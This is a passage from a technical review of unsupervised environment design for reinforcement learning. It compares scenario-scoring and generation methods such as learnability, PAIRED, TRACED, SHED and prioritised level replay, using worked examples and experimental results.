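The researchers compared SFL with domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL on grid mazes and on JaxNav with one robot and with several. They also compared it with domain randomisation and PLR on XLand-Minigrid, a grid world whose rules and goals vary. In most of these tests, they drew a large set of random solvable scenarios, found the small share where each agent did worst, and ran the agent on those again.

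SFL's agents did best on these worst cases, but the differences elsewhere were smaller. With one robot, all methods had similar average success over the whole set, and most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes. When the researchers limited the mazes to 30 walls instead of 60, SFL had no clear advantage even on the worst cases. The worst-case tests used the same random generator as training, so they show better performance on rare scenarios inside the scenario space but provide little evidence about performance outside it.

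SFL's extra episodes ran quickly because the simulator could handle up to 25,000 of them in parallel and the policy did not learn from them. Training one robot took 46 minutes with SFL and 42 with ACCEL. With several robots, the researchers gave each method the same number of policy updates, and on one machine SFL took about 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL. Some of SFL's advantage with several robots may come from the extra computing, and the extra episodes would take much longer on a slow simulator.

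Replacing MaxMC with learnability in PLR and ACCEL improved both methods, which suggests that the score was their main weakness. Another version of SFL gave the same score to every scenario with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1. It did worse than SFL with p(1 − p) but still beat the older UED methods on single-robot JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Much of SFL's benefit therefore seems to come from discarding scenarios that the agent always or never solves, and the exact formula matters less.

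The most informative comparison used a score close to true regret. The researchers sampled only solvable scenarios and scored each by 1 − p. On single-robot JaxNav, this was the only method to match SFL on both the worst cases and the hand-designed tests. When they allowed unsolvable scenarios, the same score performed poorly because it gave those scenarios high scores. Regret worked well when the researchers could calculate it, so the experiments are evidence against PVL and MaxMC but not against regret itself.

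### Learning progress

Another approach is to measure whether training on a scenario has already helped. Early curriculum methods worked this way, and the idea has returned in new forms. *Beyond Solvability* (2026), which selects tasks for training language models, gives task x the score

(1 − r̄_early(x)) × max(0, Δ(x)),

where r̄_early is the average reward early in training and Δ is the improvement since then. A task that goes from 0.2 to 0.5 scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and one that goes from 0.8 to 0.9 scores only 0.02. The first factor lowers the score of tasks that were nearly mastered from the start, and the second removes tasks on which the model is not improving. The paper does not claim that this product is optimal, but in its tests the two factors worked better together than separately.

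Calculating learning progress requires results from at least two points in training. The score is zero for a scenario the agent has never solved and tiny for the 98% scenario. Even if the agent later mastered the 98% scenario, the score would be 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.

*PACE* scores a scenario by how much it changes the policy's parameters, which avoids waiting for reward to improve. It argues that regret reflects what is theoretically possible in a scenario rather than what the agent can learn at its present stage, and that PAIRED therefore tends to select scenarios that are too hard. Measuring parameter change also avoids errors in the value function, but a large change is not necessarily an improvement.

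### Adding prediction error to regret estimates

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, keep regret as the target and try to estimate it better. They split the regret of an action into three parts: the error in the value estimate, the immediate reward lost by not taking the best action, and the future value lost. They argue that PVL measures only the first part. The third depends on what the world does next, so they train a network to predict the next state and add its average error, which they call ATPL:

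estimated regret = PVL + α × ATPL

Cho and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the prediction error sets an upper limit on one component of the future-value term. That component can still be low when the error is high. Prediction error is also high in scenarios that behave randomly, and they acknowledge that highly random environments would make the estimate noisy.

TRACED also favours scenarios that seem to help the agent learn others. The "co-learnability" of a scenario used in round k is the average drop in estimated regret, Dⱼ(k) − Dⱼ(k + 1), over the scenarios j replayed in the next round, where Dⱼ(k) is the estimated regret of scenario j in round k. TRACED ranks scenarios by their estimated regret plus β times their co-learnability. Co-learnability is a crude measure of influence, because all scenarios used in the same round get the same credit for any improvement.

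After 10,000 policy updates, TRACED's agents solved an average of 66% of attempts on 12 unseen mazes, compared with 54% for ACCEL's. After 20,000 updates, ACCEL reached 60% and a version of PLR that trains only on stored scenarios reached 65%. TRACED therefore roughly matched the best alternative with half the updates, in 14 hours instead of 32. In a test with several JaxNav robots, TRACED performed about as well as SFL without SFL's separate evaluation episodes. However, this comparison had only three training runs per method and a much shorter training period than the original SFL experiments.

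It is less clear which part of TRACED is responsible. In one set of maze experiments, removing the prediction-error term reduced the success rate from 70% to 40%, and removing co-learnability reduced it to 65%. In another set, the researchers set each term's weight to zero, which should have the same effect. But this time co-learnability appeared more important, with success falling to 50% without it and 60% without prediction error.

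### Novelty

Novelty scores ignore success and look for unfamiliar experiences. The simplest version compares the settings of a new scenario with those of earlier ones, but moving a wall that the agent never reaches changes the settings without changing anything the agent experiences. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, instead compare what the agent sees and does. Their method, CENIE, stores recent pairs of states and actions and fits a Gaussian mixture model to them, which is a sum of bell curves that estimates how common each kind of experience has been. It then runs the agent in a candidate scenario and calculates

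novelty = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ),

where xₜ is the state and action at step t and p(xₜ) is its estimated density under the model, not a success rate. If the density is 0.1 at every step, the novelty is 2.3. If it is 0.001, the novelty is 6.9.

CENIE ranks stored scenarios separately by novelty and by estimated regret, and mixes the two resulting sets of probabilities. Teoh and colleagues tested it in a car-racing simulator that builds tracks from curves with 12 control points. The 20 test tracks were copies of Formula One circuits, which such curves cannot reproduce, so they lay outside the scenario space. These were the average returns of PLR's agents with different scores:

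| Score used by PLR | Average return on the 20 circuits |
|---|---|
| Estimated regret (PVL) | 392 |
| Novelty | 465 |
| Both | 553 |

On a maze much larger than any in training, novelty also raised PLR's success rate from under 10% to nearly 50%, but it made little difference to ACCEL.

In a simulated walking task, Teoh and colleagues measured how much of the range of possible states and actions each agent experienced. Adding novelty raised this coverage from 43.4% to 55.3% for PLR and from 42.5% to 47.6% for ACCEL. Coverage only partly explains good performance, since ACCEL's agents covered less than PLR's but did better in unfamiliar terrain. ACCEL had mostly replayed easy and moderate terrain, but with novelty it increasingly chose challenging terrain as well.

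In the walking task, novelty alone did no better than estimated regret with PLR and did worse with ACCEL. Teoh and colleagues recommend combining novelty and regret, particularly where the range of possible experience is very large.

An agent can have a novel experience without succeeding, so scoring scenarios by novelty can identify solvable ones that the agent has never solved. But an impossible scenario may look just as novel, and a dangerous failure on a familiar-looking road may not look novel.

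### The case for keeping regret as the target

Learnability and learning progress mainly indicate what the agent can learn next. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best achievable performance, which is closer to what a developer needs to know before relying on the agent. True regret also rises with the severity of a failure and stays high for a solvable scenario that the agent always fails. It is the quantity used in Dennis and colleagues' theorem about minimax regret.

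Two main arguments weigh against using regret to choose every training scenario. First, some regret is irreducible, as in the two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, and a generator that seeks the highest regret can get stuck on such cases. Second, the hardest scenarios may teach the agent little at its current stage. Rutherford and colleagues replaced p(1 − p) in SFL with a score that approximated regret but excluded scenarios with no successes. With this score, SFL worked about as well on JaxNav but poorly on XLand-Minigrid.

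These objections apply more to the order of training than to its goal. A developer could choose most training scenarios by learnability but reserve some training for solvable scenarios with high regret, calculated from a reward that penalises serious failures. This would keep a manoeuvre with a 98% success rate in training while its rare failures were still dangerous.

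## Training a generator to build hard scenarios

A scoring rule can only rank existing scenarios, and a random sampler may almost never produce a useful one. The alternative is to train the generator, a neural network that builds a scenario, receives a reward based on how the agent performs in it, and learns by reinforcement learning to build scenarios that get higher rewards. Many papers call this network the adversary or the teacher.

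### Why rewarding failure alone produces impossible scenarios

A generator rewarded only for the agent's failure gets the most reward by making the task impossible, as the hopping robot's adversary did. In a maze, it can do this by walling in the goal with at most four blocks. Both then stop learning, because the agent has no successes to learn from and the generator already has the highest possible reward.

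Dennis and colleagues trained a "minimax" generator of this kind to build mazes. Agents trained with it could solve routes only about as long as agents trained on random mazes could. Using three generators and three agents, paired at random for each episode, made little difference. That version imitated POET, an earlier system that generates terrain for a simulated walking robot. POET filters its terrain with a reward threshold, but a person has to choose the threshold, and POET uses a lot of computation on terrain it then discards.

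### How PAIRED works

PAIRED stands for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants to train. The antagonist is a second agent, whose successes show that a scenario is solvable. Each round of training has four steps:

1. **The generator builds a maze.** It observes the whole grid, the number of objects placed so far and a random vector, which lets it vary its designs. It places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks. Choosing an occupied square for a block does nothing, so the generator can use fewer than 50.
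2. **Both agents play.** Each plays several episodes in the maze, without observing the other.
3. **The algorithm estimates regret.** It subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return: regret ≈ maxᵢ Rᵢᴬ − (1/M) Σₘ Rₘᴾ, where Rᴬ and Rᴾ are the two agents' returns and M is the number of episodes.
4. **All three networks update.** The generator and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

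If the generator walls in the goal, both agents score 0, the regret is 0 and the generator gains nothing.

Both agents learned to solve longer routes when their reward in step 4 was the ordinary maze reward instead of regret. The generator always trained on regret. Dennis and colleagues suspect that regret is a noisy reward for an agent because it depends on how well the other agent happened to play.

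The way the generator places objects mattered even more. In an alternative design, the generator went through all 169 squares in order and placed a wall, the goal, the agent or nothing on each. The routes agents could solve then averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the design above. This is probably because an untrained generator of this type mostly produces impossible mazes, so neither agent can learn and the regret stays at zero. PAIRED doesn't reward the generator for impossible scenarios, but training still needs some solvable ones to start from.

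### One update with numbers

The returns below are made up, but they follow the usual maze reward, in which faster successes earn more. Each agent plays four episodes.

| Maze | Antagonist's returns | Protagonist's returns | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled in | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Open grid | 0.95, 0.94, 0.95, 0.93 | 0.94, 0.95, 0.93, 0.94 | 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 |
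| Short detour | 0.91, 0.88, 0, 0.90 | 0, 0, 0.80, 0 | 0.91 − 0.20 = 0.71 |
| Long route | 0, 0.46, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.46 − 0 = 0.46 |

Suppose the generator has been averaging a reward of about 0.3 per maze and now builds the short detour. The regret of 0.71 is higher than expected, so the update makes every placement in that maze more likely. The protagonist's update makes it more likely to repeat what it did in its third episode, the only one in which it reached the goal. The antagonist's update does the same for its three successful episodes.

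After more practice, the protagonist might solve the short detour in three episodes out of four, with an average return of 0.60. Regret on the short detour then falls to 0.31, so the generator now gets more reward from the long route, where regret is 0.46. If the generator switches to long routes, it produces a curriculum without anyone having to design one.

The generator builds the short detour first because the reward includes a bonus for speed. The antagonist can get 0.91 in a short maze but only 0.46 in a long one, so the largest regret comes from the easiest maze that the protagonist fails. The bonus therefore helps order the training from easy to hard, though it breaks the gap condition in the theorem about minimax regret and success. With the bonus, the generator also gets less reward for rare, difficult scenarios than for easy failures, so it may not reach them until the protagonist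 has mastered the easier mazes.

Comparing a best return with an average also inflates the regret estimate. Suppose the two agents have the same policy and each earns 1 in half its episodes and 0 in the rest. The antagonist's best return in four episodes then averages 0.94 and the protagonist's return averages 0.5, so the estimated regret is 0.44. The estimate therefore partly measures how inconsistent an agent's returns are, as learnability does. Dennis and colleagues kept this comparison because it reduced noise and gave the generator a clearer reward for difficult but solvable mazes.

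### The equilibrium theorem

PAIRED's protagonist provably has a minimax regret policy if training settles at a point that meets two conditions. First, the generator, antagonist and protagonist are in a Nash equilibrium, so none of them can do better by changing alone. Second, the generator and antagonist are jointly a best response to the protagonist, so they could not raise the regret even by changing together.

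The proof treats the generator and antagonist as a single player who chooses both the scenario and the antagonist's policy. This player tries to raise the difference between the antagonist's and protagonist's returns, and the protagonist tries to lower it, so the game is two-player and zero-sum. If the combined player chooses optimally, the antagonist's return is the best achievable in the chosen scenario, and the difference is the true regret. In an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, each player's strategy gives the best result that player can guarantee against any opponent, which for the protagonist is the smallest possible worst-case regret.

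A simple case shows why the joint condition is necessary. Suppose there are only two mazes, a plain corridor and one whose goal is behind a locked door. Both agents solve the corridor for a return of 1, neither can use a key, and the generator always builds the corridor. The regret is zero, and no single change can raise it:

- If the generator switches to the locked door, both agents score 0.
- If the antagonist learns to use keys, this makes no difference in the corridor.

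This is a Nash equilibrium, yet the protagonist's true regret in the locked-door maze is 1. The generator and antagonist would have to change together to expose that regret. This problem is especially likely with scenarios that require an unusual skill, because the antagonist can't practice the skill until the generator builds them.

Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that, at equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every scenario. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so the regret at equilibrium cannot be above zero. No other scenario can give a positive regret either, because the generator would switch to it. The locked-door example satisfies this result, since both agents score 0 there. The strength of the guarantee depends on how good the antagonist is.

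Training may not reach either kind of equilibrium. Each network takes small steps based on the current behaviour of the other two, which are also changing. The three can keep adjusting to one another indefinitely, for instance if the protagonist loses its ability to solve one type of maze while training on another.

Some indirect evidence suggests that coordination between the generator and the antagonist matters. Dennis and colleagues tried two versions of PAIRED with no fixed antagonist, in which the agent that did best in a maze was treated as the antagonist. Both versions did better than the minimax generator and domain randomisation on difficult mazes, but worse than the original PAIRED.

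### The 2020 experiments

The main test used hand-designed mazes with long routes that the agents had never seen. These were the success rates on the two hardest:

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax generator | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 50 attempts, ten by each of five separately trained agents, so 18% is nine successes. The researchers also chose their training settings using a different labyrinth and a different maze, so the test was less novel than it might seem, although the minimax generator had the same advantage.

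The generated mazes help explain PAIRED's lead. They began with few blocks and short routes and became more complex. An agent moving through the later mazes saw views much like those in a real maze. In 2020, the results were important evidence that a generator could learn to build useful structure. A year later, Jiang and colleagues beat PAIRED's success rates by storing and replaying random mazes, with less than a tenth of the training steps.

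The other experiment used the simulated hopping robot. The generator chose a force for each joint at each moment without observing the robot. Over 300 training rounds, the experimenters raised the limit on these forces from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength. Unlike the minimax generator, the PAIRED generator kept the task feasible after they removed the remaining restrictions, because the antagonist faced the same forces and the generator received no reward if both agents fell.

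Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents outside the generator's scenario space by changing the robot's mass and friction, which the generator could not control. PAIRED's agents did better than the minimax agents. This is encouraging evidence, though from a single robot, that practice against one kind of disturbance can help with another.

### Building web pages

A maze generator can put a block on almost any square and still produce a meaningful maze, but the parts of a web page have to match. If a generator puts the label "First Name" above a box for a username, no agent can tell what to type there. In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) avoided many such errors by giving the generator 40 ready-made components, such as a labelled text box, a menu bar or a shopping cart.

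Twenty-six of the components are active, meaning they add something to the agent's instructions. Adding a box for a departure date, for example, also adds a date that the agent has to enter. The other 14, such as a row of product pictures, are passive and mostly serve as distractions. The generator first chooses how many pages the site will have. At each later step, it chooses a component and a page to put it on, or skips the step.

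The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and −1 for failing. It also receives smaller rewards for filling in fields correctly and a small penalty for each step.

The original PAIRED failed to learn in this setting. Early in training, both agents fail in similar ways, so the difference between their returns is close to zero and gives the generator little signal to learn from. Gur and colleagues made two changes.

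They first replaced the fixed antagonist with a flexible one. The regret becomes the better agent's return minus the average of the two, max(Rᴬ, Rᴾ) − (Rᴬ + Rᴾ)/2. This is half the absolute difference between the returns, so it is never negative, and the weaker agent always has a higher return to match. If two equally capable agents each succeed with probability p, and success earns 1 and failure 0, this regret averages p(1 − p), which is the learnability score.

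They also tied the size of the site to the agents' progress with a budget term, which the generator tries to make as small as possible:

budget term = R × Σᵢ log P(skip at step i),

where R is the better agent's return. Suppose that the generator raises its chance of skipping a step from 0.2 to 0.5, which changes the logarithm from −1.61 to −0.69. If R is −0.5, the term for that step falls from 0.80 to 0.35, so the generator learns to skip more and build simpler sites while the agents are failing. If R is 0.5, the term rises from −0.80 to −0.35, so the generator learns to skip less and add more components. This gives the generator useful feedback even when both agents fail equally badly and the regret is zero.

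The researchers tested the agents on login, address, payment, flight-booking and shopping sites at four levels of difficulty. The agents had never trained on these sites, but the sites used the same components, so they were probably in or close to the scenario space. With both changes, agents completed more than 80% of tasks at the easiest level and did well as difficulty increased. The flexible regret accounted for much of the improvement, and the budget helped both the flexible version and the original PAIRED.

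Early in training, a curriculum that added components on a fixed schedule did better than flexible PAIRED. Its agents later got worse because the schedule kept making the sites harder whether or not the agents could handle them.

The benefit of a flexible antagonist seems to contradict the maze experiments, where the flexible antagonist did worse than a fixed one. This may be because the best maze runs already replaced negative regret with zero, which removed part of the problem that flexibility solves. Coordination between the generator and antagonist may also matter less when the main difficulty is getting any feedback.

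### Why generators get stuck

A learned generator is hard to train, even with a sensible reward. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) traces many of PAIRED's disappointing results to this problem.

**Sparse credit.** The maze generator makes 52 choices and receives a single reward for the finished maze. If three walls caused the protagonist's failure and the other 47 were irrelevant, the update still makes all 50 more likely. The generator needs many mazes to learn which walls matter, and the agents change in the meantime, so the same maze may earn a different reward later.

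**Entropy collapse.** Entropy measures how evenly the generator spreads its choices. It is about 5.1 when 169 squares are equally likely and 0 when the generator always picks the same square. In the maze experiments, the entropy of PAIRED's generator collapsed before training finished. The generator settled on a narrow range of sparse mazes, and the agents trained on them did poorly on complex ones.

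The generator adapts slowly to changes in the protagonist because it can respond only through gradual updates to its network. By the time it has learned to build a certain type of maze, that type may no longer be useful for training the protagonist. Jiang and colleagues found that PAIRED's mazes eventually became as complex as those chosen by replay methods, but this took many times more updates.

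Early in training on the car-racing simulator, the generator found tracks on which the antagonist happened to do better, and the protagonist never caught up. The tracks then became simpler. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist handled easily, although both agents used the same learning algorithm and trained on the same tracks.

An example with made-up returns shows why the generator did not move on. If the antagonist scores 900 on a round track and the protagonist scores 100, the regret is 800. If they score 500 and 0 on a twisting track, the regret is only 500. The generator therefore keeps drawing round tracks as long as the protagonist fails to learn from them. A perfect estimate of regret would not help, because the protagonist really could do much better on the round track. The error is assuming that training on high-regret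 tracks will reduce the regret. A variant called REPAIRED, which adds a store of past tracks, lessened the problem but did not remove it.

### Repairs to PAIRED

The repairs Mediratta and colleagues tested included an entropy bonus and behaviour cloning. The entropy bonus rewarded the generator and both agents for keeping their choices varied. Behaviour cloning trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist, using a penalty that grew as the protagonist's action probabilities moved away from the antagonist's. The antagonist thus served as a demonstrator on exactly the scenarios where the protagonist was stuck. In the two-way version, the antagonist also imitated the protagonist.

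They trained agents on car-racing tracks and on two sets of mazes, one with a budget of 25 blocks and one with up to 60. These were the average results on the 20 Formula One circuits, again outside the scenario space, and on 12 difficult mazes:

| Method | Circuits (return) | Mazes after training with 25 blocks (success) | Mazes after training with up to 60 blocks (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
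| Entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| One-way cloning | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| Two-way cloning | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| One-way cloning and bonus | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| Two-way cloning and bonus | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Replay or editing method | 531 | 64% | 61% |

The last row is the version of PLR that trains only on stored scenarios, except for the final column, which is ACCEL.

The entropy bonus was the most reliable fix, improving all three results by a wide margin. This suggests that PAIRED's poor reputation came partly from generators that had stopped exploring. Cloning alone was unreliable and sometimes made PAIRED worse. Combined with the bonus, it produced the best result on the circuits, where the protagonist had fallen far behind. In the 25-block mazes, the two agents performed about equally well, so the antagonist had little to gain from copying the protagonist, and two-way cloning did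 worse than one-way.

Cloning can teach the protagonist only what the antagonist has already learned, so it doesn't help in scenarios that neither agent can solve. If the two agents become very similar, the regret between them shrinks and the generator loses some of its feedback.

The repaired versions of PAIRED were competitive with replay and editing but beat them only on the circuits. On the mazes, ACCEL trained for 400 million simulation steps and the PAIRED versions for 250 million, so that comparison was not quite equal. Mediratta and colleagues also tuned their settings on three of the 20 circuits and three of the 12 mazes, so the averages are not fully independent of the tuning.

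Their third repair removed the learned generator. The algorithm made random edits to stored scenarios, as ACCEL does, and used PAIRED's two agents to score the results. On a simulated two-legged walker, this did better than PAIRED but worse than ACCEL with its usual score, positive value loss. In mazes, it did worse than PAIRED with an entropy bonus. So the difficulty of training the generator was only part of the problem, and comparing two agents did not produce a better score than positive value loss, which is estimated from one agent's predictions and takes less compute.

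### Planning a short curriculum

PAIRED generates scenarios for as long as training continues. This is impractical if each scenario takes a lot of time or money to create, for example because someone has to set it up with real equipment. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) allows only 50 training scenarios per student. Its method, SHED, trains a teacher that can reuse its experience on new students.

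SHED has no antagonist. Before each choice, the teacher observes the student's scores on 10 or 15 fixed evaluation scenarios, which serve as a rough profile of what the student can do. It then sets the parameters of the next training scenario, the student practises there, and the student takes the evaluation again. The teacher's reward is

Σᵢ ωᵢ − η × cv,

where ωᵢ is the change in the student's score on evaluation scenario i and η is a weight. The term cv is the coefficient of variation of these changes, their standard deviation divided by their mean, so it penalises uneven progress. Changes of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a cv of 0, while changes of 0.3, 0 and 0 have the same total but a cv of about 1.7.

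This formula works poorly when gains and losses nearly cancel. Changes of 0.10 and −0.08 add up to 0.02, but their cv is about 12.7, so the penalty is much larger than the progress unless η is very small.

Collecting data for the teacher is slow because each choice produces a result only after the student has trained. SHED supplements the real data with output from a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in stages. The model predicts the student's evaluation scores after training on a given scenario, rather than generating scenarios itself, so the teacher can also learn from simulated students.

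Li and colleagues tested SHED on a lunar lander, a two-legged walker and mazes. In all three, its students had the highest average performance on unseen scenarios, ahead of those trained with domain randomisation, PAIRED and ACCEL, and their results varied less between runs. Without the diffusion model, the same teacher only matched ACCEL on the lander and the mazes, so the simulated students seem to have helped.

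The budget of 50 scenarios applies only once the teacher is trained. Training the teacher took 50 students with 50 scenarios each, or 2,500 in total, so SHED saves effort only if the developer then trains many students. The short runs also put ACCEL at a disadvantage. Each student received 1,000 updates, whereas ACCEL's original experiments used 30,000, which gave its edits far more time to make scenarios harder.

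SHED's main weakness for rare scenarios is its evaluation set. Li and colleagues argue that a finite set can represent a student's abilities if small changes to a scenario cause only small changes in performance. This condition often fails in mazes, where moving one wall can block the only route. Even where it holds, the number of evaluation scenarios needed grows quickly with the number of parameters. Dividing each of the walker's eight parameters into ten intervals gives 10⁸ combinations, but the experiment used 15 evaluation scenarios. The teacher gets no reward for improving a skill that those 15 do not test. The final test scenarios were also drawn at random, so SHED's results show better typical performance inside the scenario space but provide little evidence about rare failures.

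SHED also avoids the long sequence of choices that makes PAIRED's generator hard to train. Its maze teacher chooses only broad features, such as size and the number of turns, and ChatGPT draws a maze to match. This makes the teacher's task much easier, but the teacher can't place a particular wall where the student is weak. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may become less efficient when the teacher has many parameters to control, and that random generation may then work better. They also describe a compromise from earlier work by Azad and colleagues, in which a separate network compresses complex scenarios into a short list of numbers and the generator learns to choose those numbers instead of every detail.

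## Selecting, replaying and editing scenarios

A learned generator needs a lot of feedback before it builds useful scenarios. Instead of training a generator, replay methods draw scenarios at random, store those with high scores and have the agent practise on them repeatedly. Editing methods also make small changes to the stored scenarios, so new scenarios build on ones that already scored well.

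### Prioritised level replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced the basic method, PLR. It works with any simulator that can recreate a scenario from an identifier such as a random seed. PLR keeps a buffer of past scenarios and repeats four steps:

1. **Sample or replay.** With a set probability, often one half, PLR picks a scenario from the buffer. Otherwise it draws a new one at random.
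2. **Play and train.** The agent plays an episode in the scenario and learns from it.
3. **Score.** PLR calculates a score from that episode, such as positive value loss, and records when the episode took place.
4. **Store.** If the buffer is full, PLR finds the stored scenario with the lowest chance of replay and replaces it if the new one has a higher score.

The chance of replaying stored scenario i combines its score with its staleness, the time since the agent last played it:

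P(i) = (1 − ρ) × P_S(i) + ρ × P_C(i)

P_S(i) = (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β)

P_C(i) = (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

The highest-scoring scenario has rank 1. A lower temperature β makes replay favour the top ranks more strongly. In the staleness term, c is the number of episodes so far and Cᵢ is the episode in which the agent last played scenario i. The coefficient ρ sets the weight given to staleness.

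Staleness matters because a score describes the policy that earned it. A scenario that was too hard 10,000 episodes ago may be ideal now, but PLR can learn this only by having the agent play it again. This is how the formula works for a buffer of three scenarios, with β = 1 and ρ = 0.3:

| Rank | Episodes since last played | Share by score | Share by staleness | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
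| 1 | 10 | 55% | 10% | 41% |
| 2 | 30 | 27% | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | 60 | 18% | 60% | 31% |

The lowest-ranked scenario is more likely to be replayed than the second because its score is the oldest. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel also tried two alternatives to ranks, making the chance of replay proportional to the score or always replaying the top scenario, but both tended to work worse.

They tested PLR on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly built levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played unseen ones. PLR significantly improved results on 10 of the 16 games compared with sampling the training levels uniformly. Mitsides and colleagues still used the rule in 2026 to choose which of DiCode's stored scenarios to replay.

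### Why robust replay does not train on new scenarios

PLR began as a practical technique with no guarantee about the resulting policy. A year later, Jiang and colleagues analysed it as a game with two teachers, a curator that selects high-regret scenarios and a random sampler. They call this arrangement dual curriculum design. Let p be the share of training that comes from the curator, with the remaining 1 − p coming directly from the random sampler.

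Suppose that the agent and both teachers reach a Nash equilibrium, and that the curator really does maximise regret. The agent's worst-case regret is then above the smallest achievable worst-case regret by at most

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p),

where B⁻ and B⁺ are the lowest and highest possible returns.

A short argument shows where a limit of this kind comes from. Let π be the agent's policy at equilibrium and π* a minimax regret policy. Suppose π* beats π by an average of d on the curator's scenarios. Since π is the best response to the whole mixture, it has to make up this loss on the random scenarios, where it can beat π* by no more than B⁺ − B⁻. Therefore

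p × d ≤ (1 − p)(B⁺ − B⁻).

The curator chose the scenarios where π has the highest regret, so π's worst-case regret cannot exceed that of π* by more than d. Dividing by p gives a bound of (B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)/p, which is no larger than the published bound when p is at least one half. When p is smaller, the published bound exceeds the full range of returns, so it holds trivially.

If returns lie between 0 and 1, the published bound is 1 at p = 0.5, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. The bound falls to 0.1 at p = 0.95 and to 0 at p = 1. The weak bound at low p reflects a real problem, since Jiang and colleagues construct a case with p = 0.5 in which an equilibrium policy has a worst-case regret of almost 0.75, although 0.5 was achievable. The reward for doing well in ordinary conditions in the random scenarios can outweigh a failure in the few scenarios that the curator selects.

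Robust PLR therefore sets p to 1. The agent still plays new random scenarios so that PLR can score them, but it learns only from replayed ones. With a replay probability of one half, the agent trains on only half of its experience.

The algorithm does not fully satisfy the assumptions of the proof. The proof's curator can choose the highest-regret scenario in the whole scenario space, while the algorithm's curator chooses from a buffer using estimated regret. It also selects a share ρ of its replays by staleness, regardless of their scores. The theorem does not establish that training will reach an equilibrium.

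### Results in mazes and on racing circuits

Jiang and colleagues also applied the idea to PAIRED. The resulting method, REPAIRED, replaces the random sampler with PAIRED's learned generator and gives each of the two agents its own buffer. The agents play newly generated scenarios without learning from them and train only on replays. Since both teachers now maximise regret, any equilibrium gives a minimax regret policy for every value of p.

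The maze agents trained for 250 million steps on mazes with up to 25 wall blocks. For racing, the test was again the 20 Formula One circuits that lie outside the scenario space. Each average covers ten training runs:

| Method | Eight types of test maze (return) | 20 Formula One circuits (return) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
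| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

Robust PLR trains on less data than ordinary PLR but doesn't need less simulation. On the circuits, it clearly beat ordinary PLR despite making half as many policy updates. In the mazes, its advantage was statistically significant only when both methods made the same number of updates. Robust PLR needed 500 million simulation steps to make that many, and it then reached 0.7.

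Robust PLR also had a higher average than the 477 scored by AttentionAgent, an earlier racing agent with a specialised network and far more training. AttentionAgent's score comes from a single trained agent, and each method outscored the other on ten of the circuits.

Replay helped PAIRED a great deal, but REPAIRED still did no better than domain randomisation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret in these domains may depend on only a few features of a scenario, which would let random search find high-regret examples quickly. They expect random search to work less well in more complex spaces.

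The number of blocks mattered as much as the choice of method. With up to 50 blocks and 500 million steps, domain randomisation and all the replay methods solved most of the test mazes almost perfectly, probably because denser random mazes already contain useful structure. PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation when both had 50 blocks. In the 2020 experiments, PAIRED's generator had 50 blocks while domain randomisation had 25, which may explain some of PAIRED's original lead.

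### What replay can do for a rare scenario

PLR can replay a scenario only after the random sampler has produced it. Suppose a scenario makes up 1 in 100,000 random draws. The chance of missing it in n draws is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, so PLR needs about 300,000 new draws for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

This is feasible in a fast simulator. Episodes in the maze experiments lasted at most 250 steps, so 250 million steps allowed at least a million episodes, about half of them in new mazes. But half a million draws give only a 5% chance of finding a scenario 100 times rarer. If each episode takes a minute, even 300,000 draws take about seven months on one simulator.

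Once the scenario is in the buffer, the agent sees it far more often. Monette, Letcher and colleagues ran PLR with a buffer of 4,000, β = 1 and ρ = 0.3 in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025). The rank weights 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/4,000 then add up to about 8.87, so the top-ranked scenario receives 1/8.87, or about 11%, of replays based on rank alone. Mixing in staleness reduces this to about 8%, which is still about 8,000 times its share of random draws.

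A lower temperature concentrates replays far more heavily on the top-ranked scenario. Jiang and colleagues used β = 0.3 in their mazes, which gives that scenario about 87% of replays before staleness is taken into account and 61% afterwards. The scenario's score normally falls as the agent improves, and other scenarios then take its place.

Scenarios further down the ranking gain much less. With β = 1, the scenario ranked 2,000th receives about 1 in 9,000 replays if its staleness is average. This is 11 times its natural frequency, and most of the increase comes from the staleness term.

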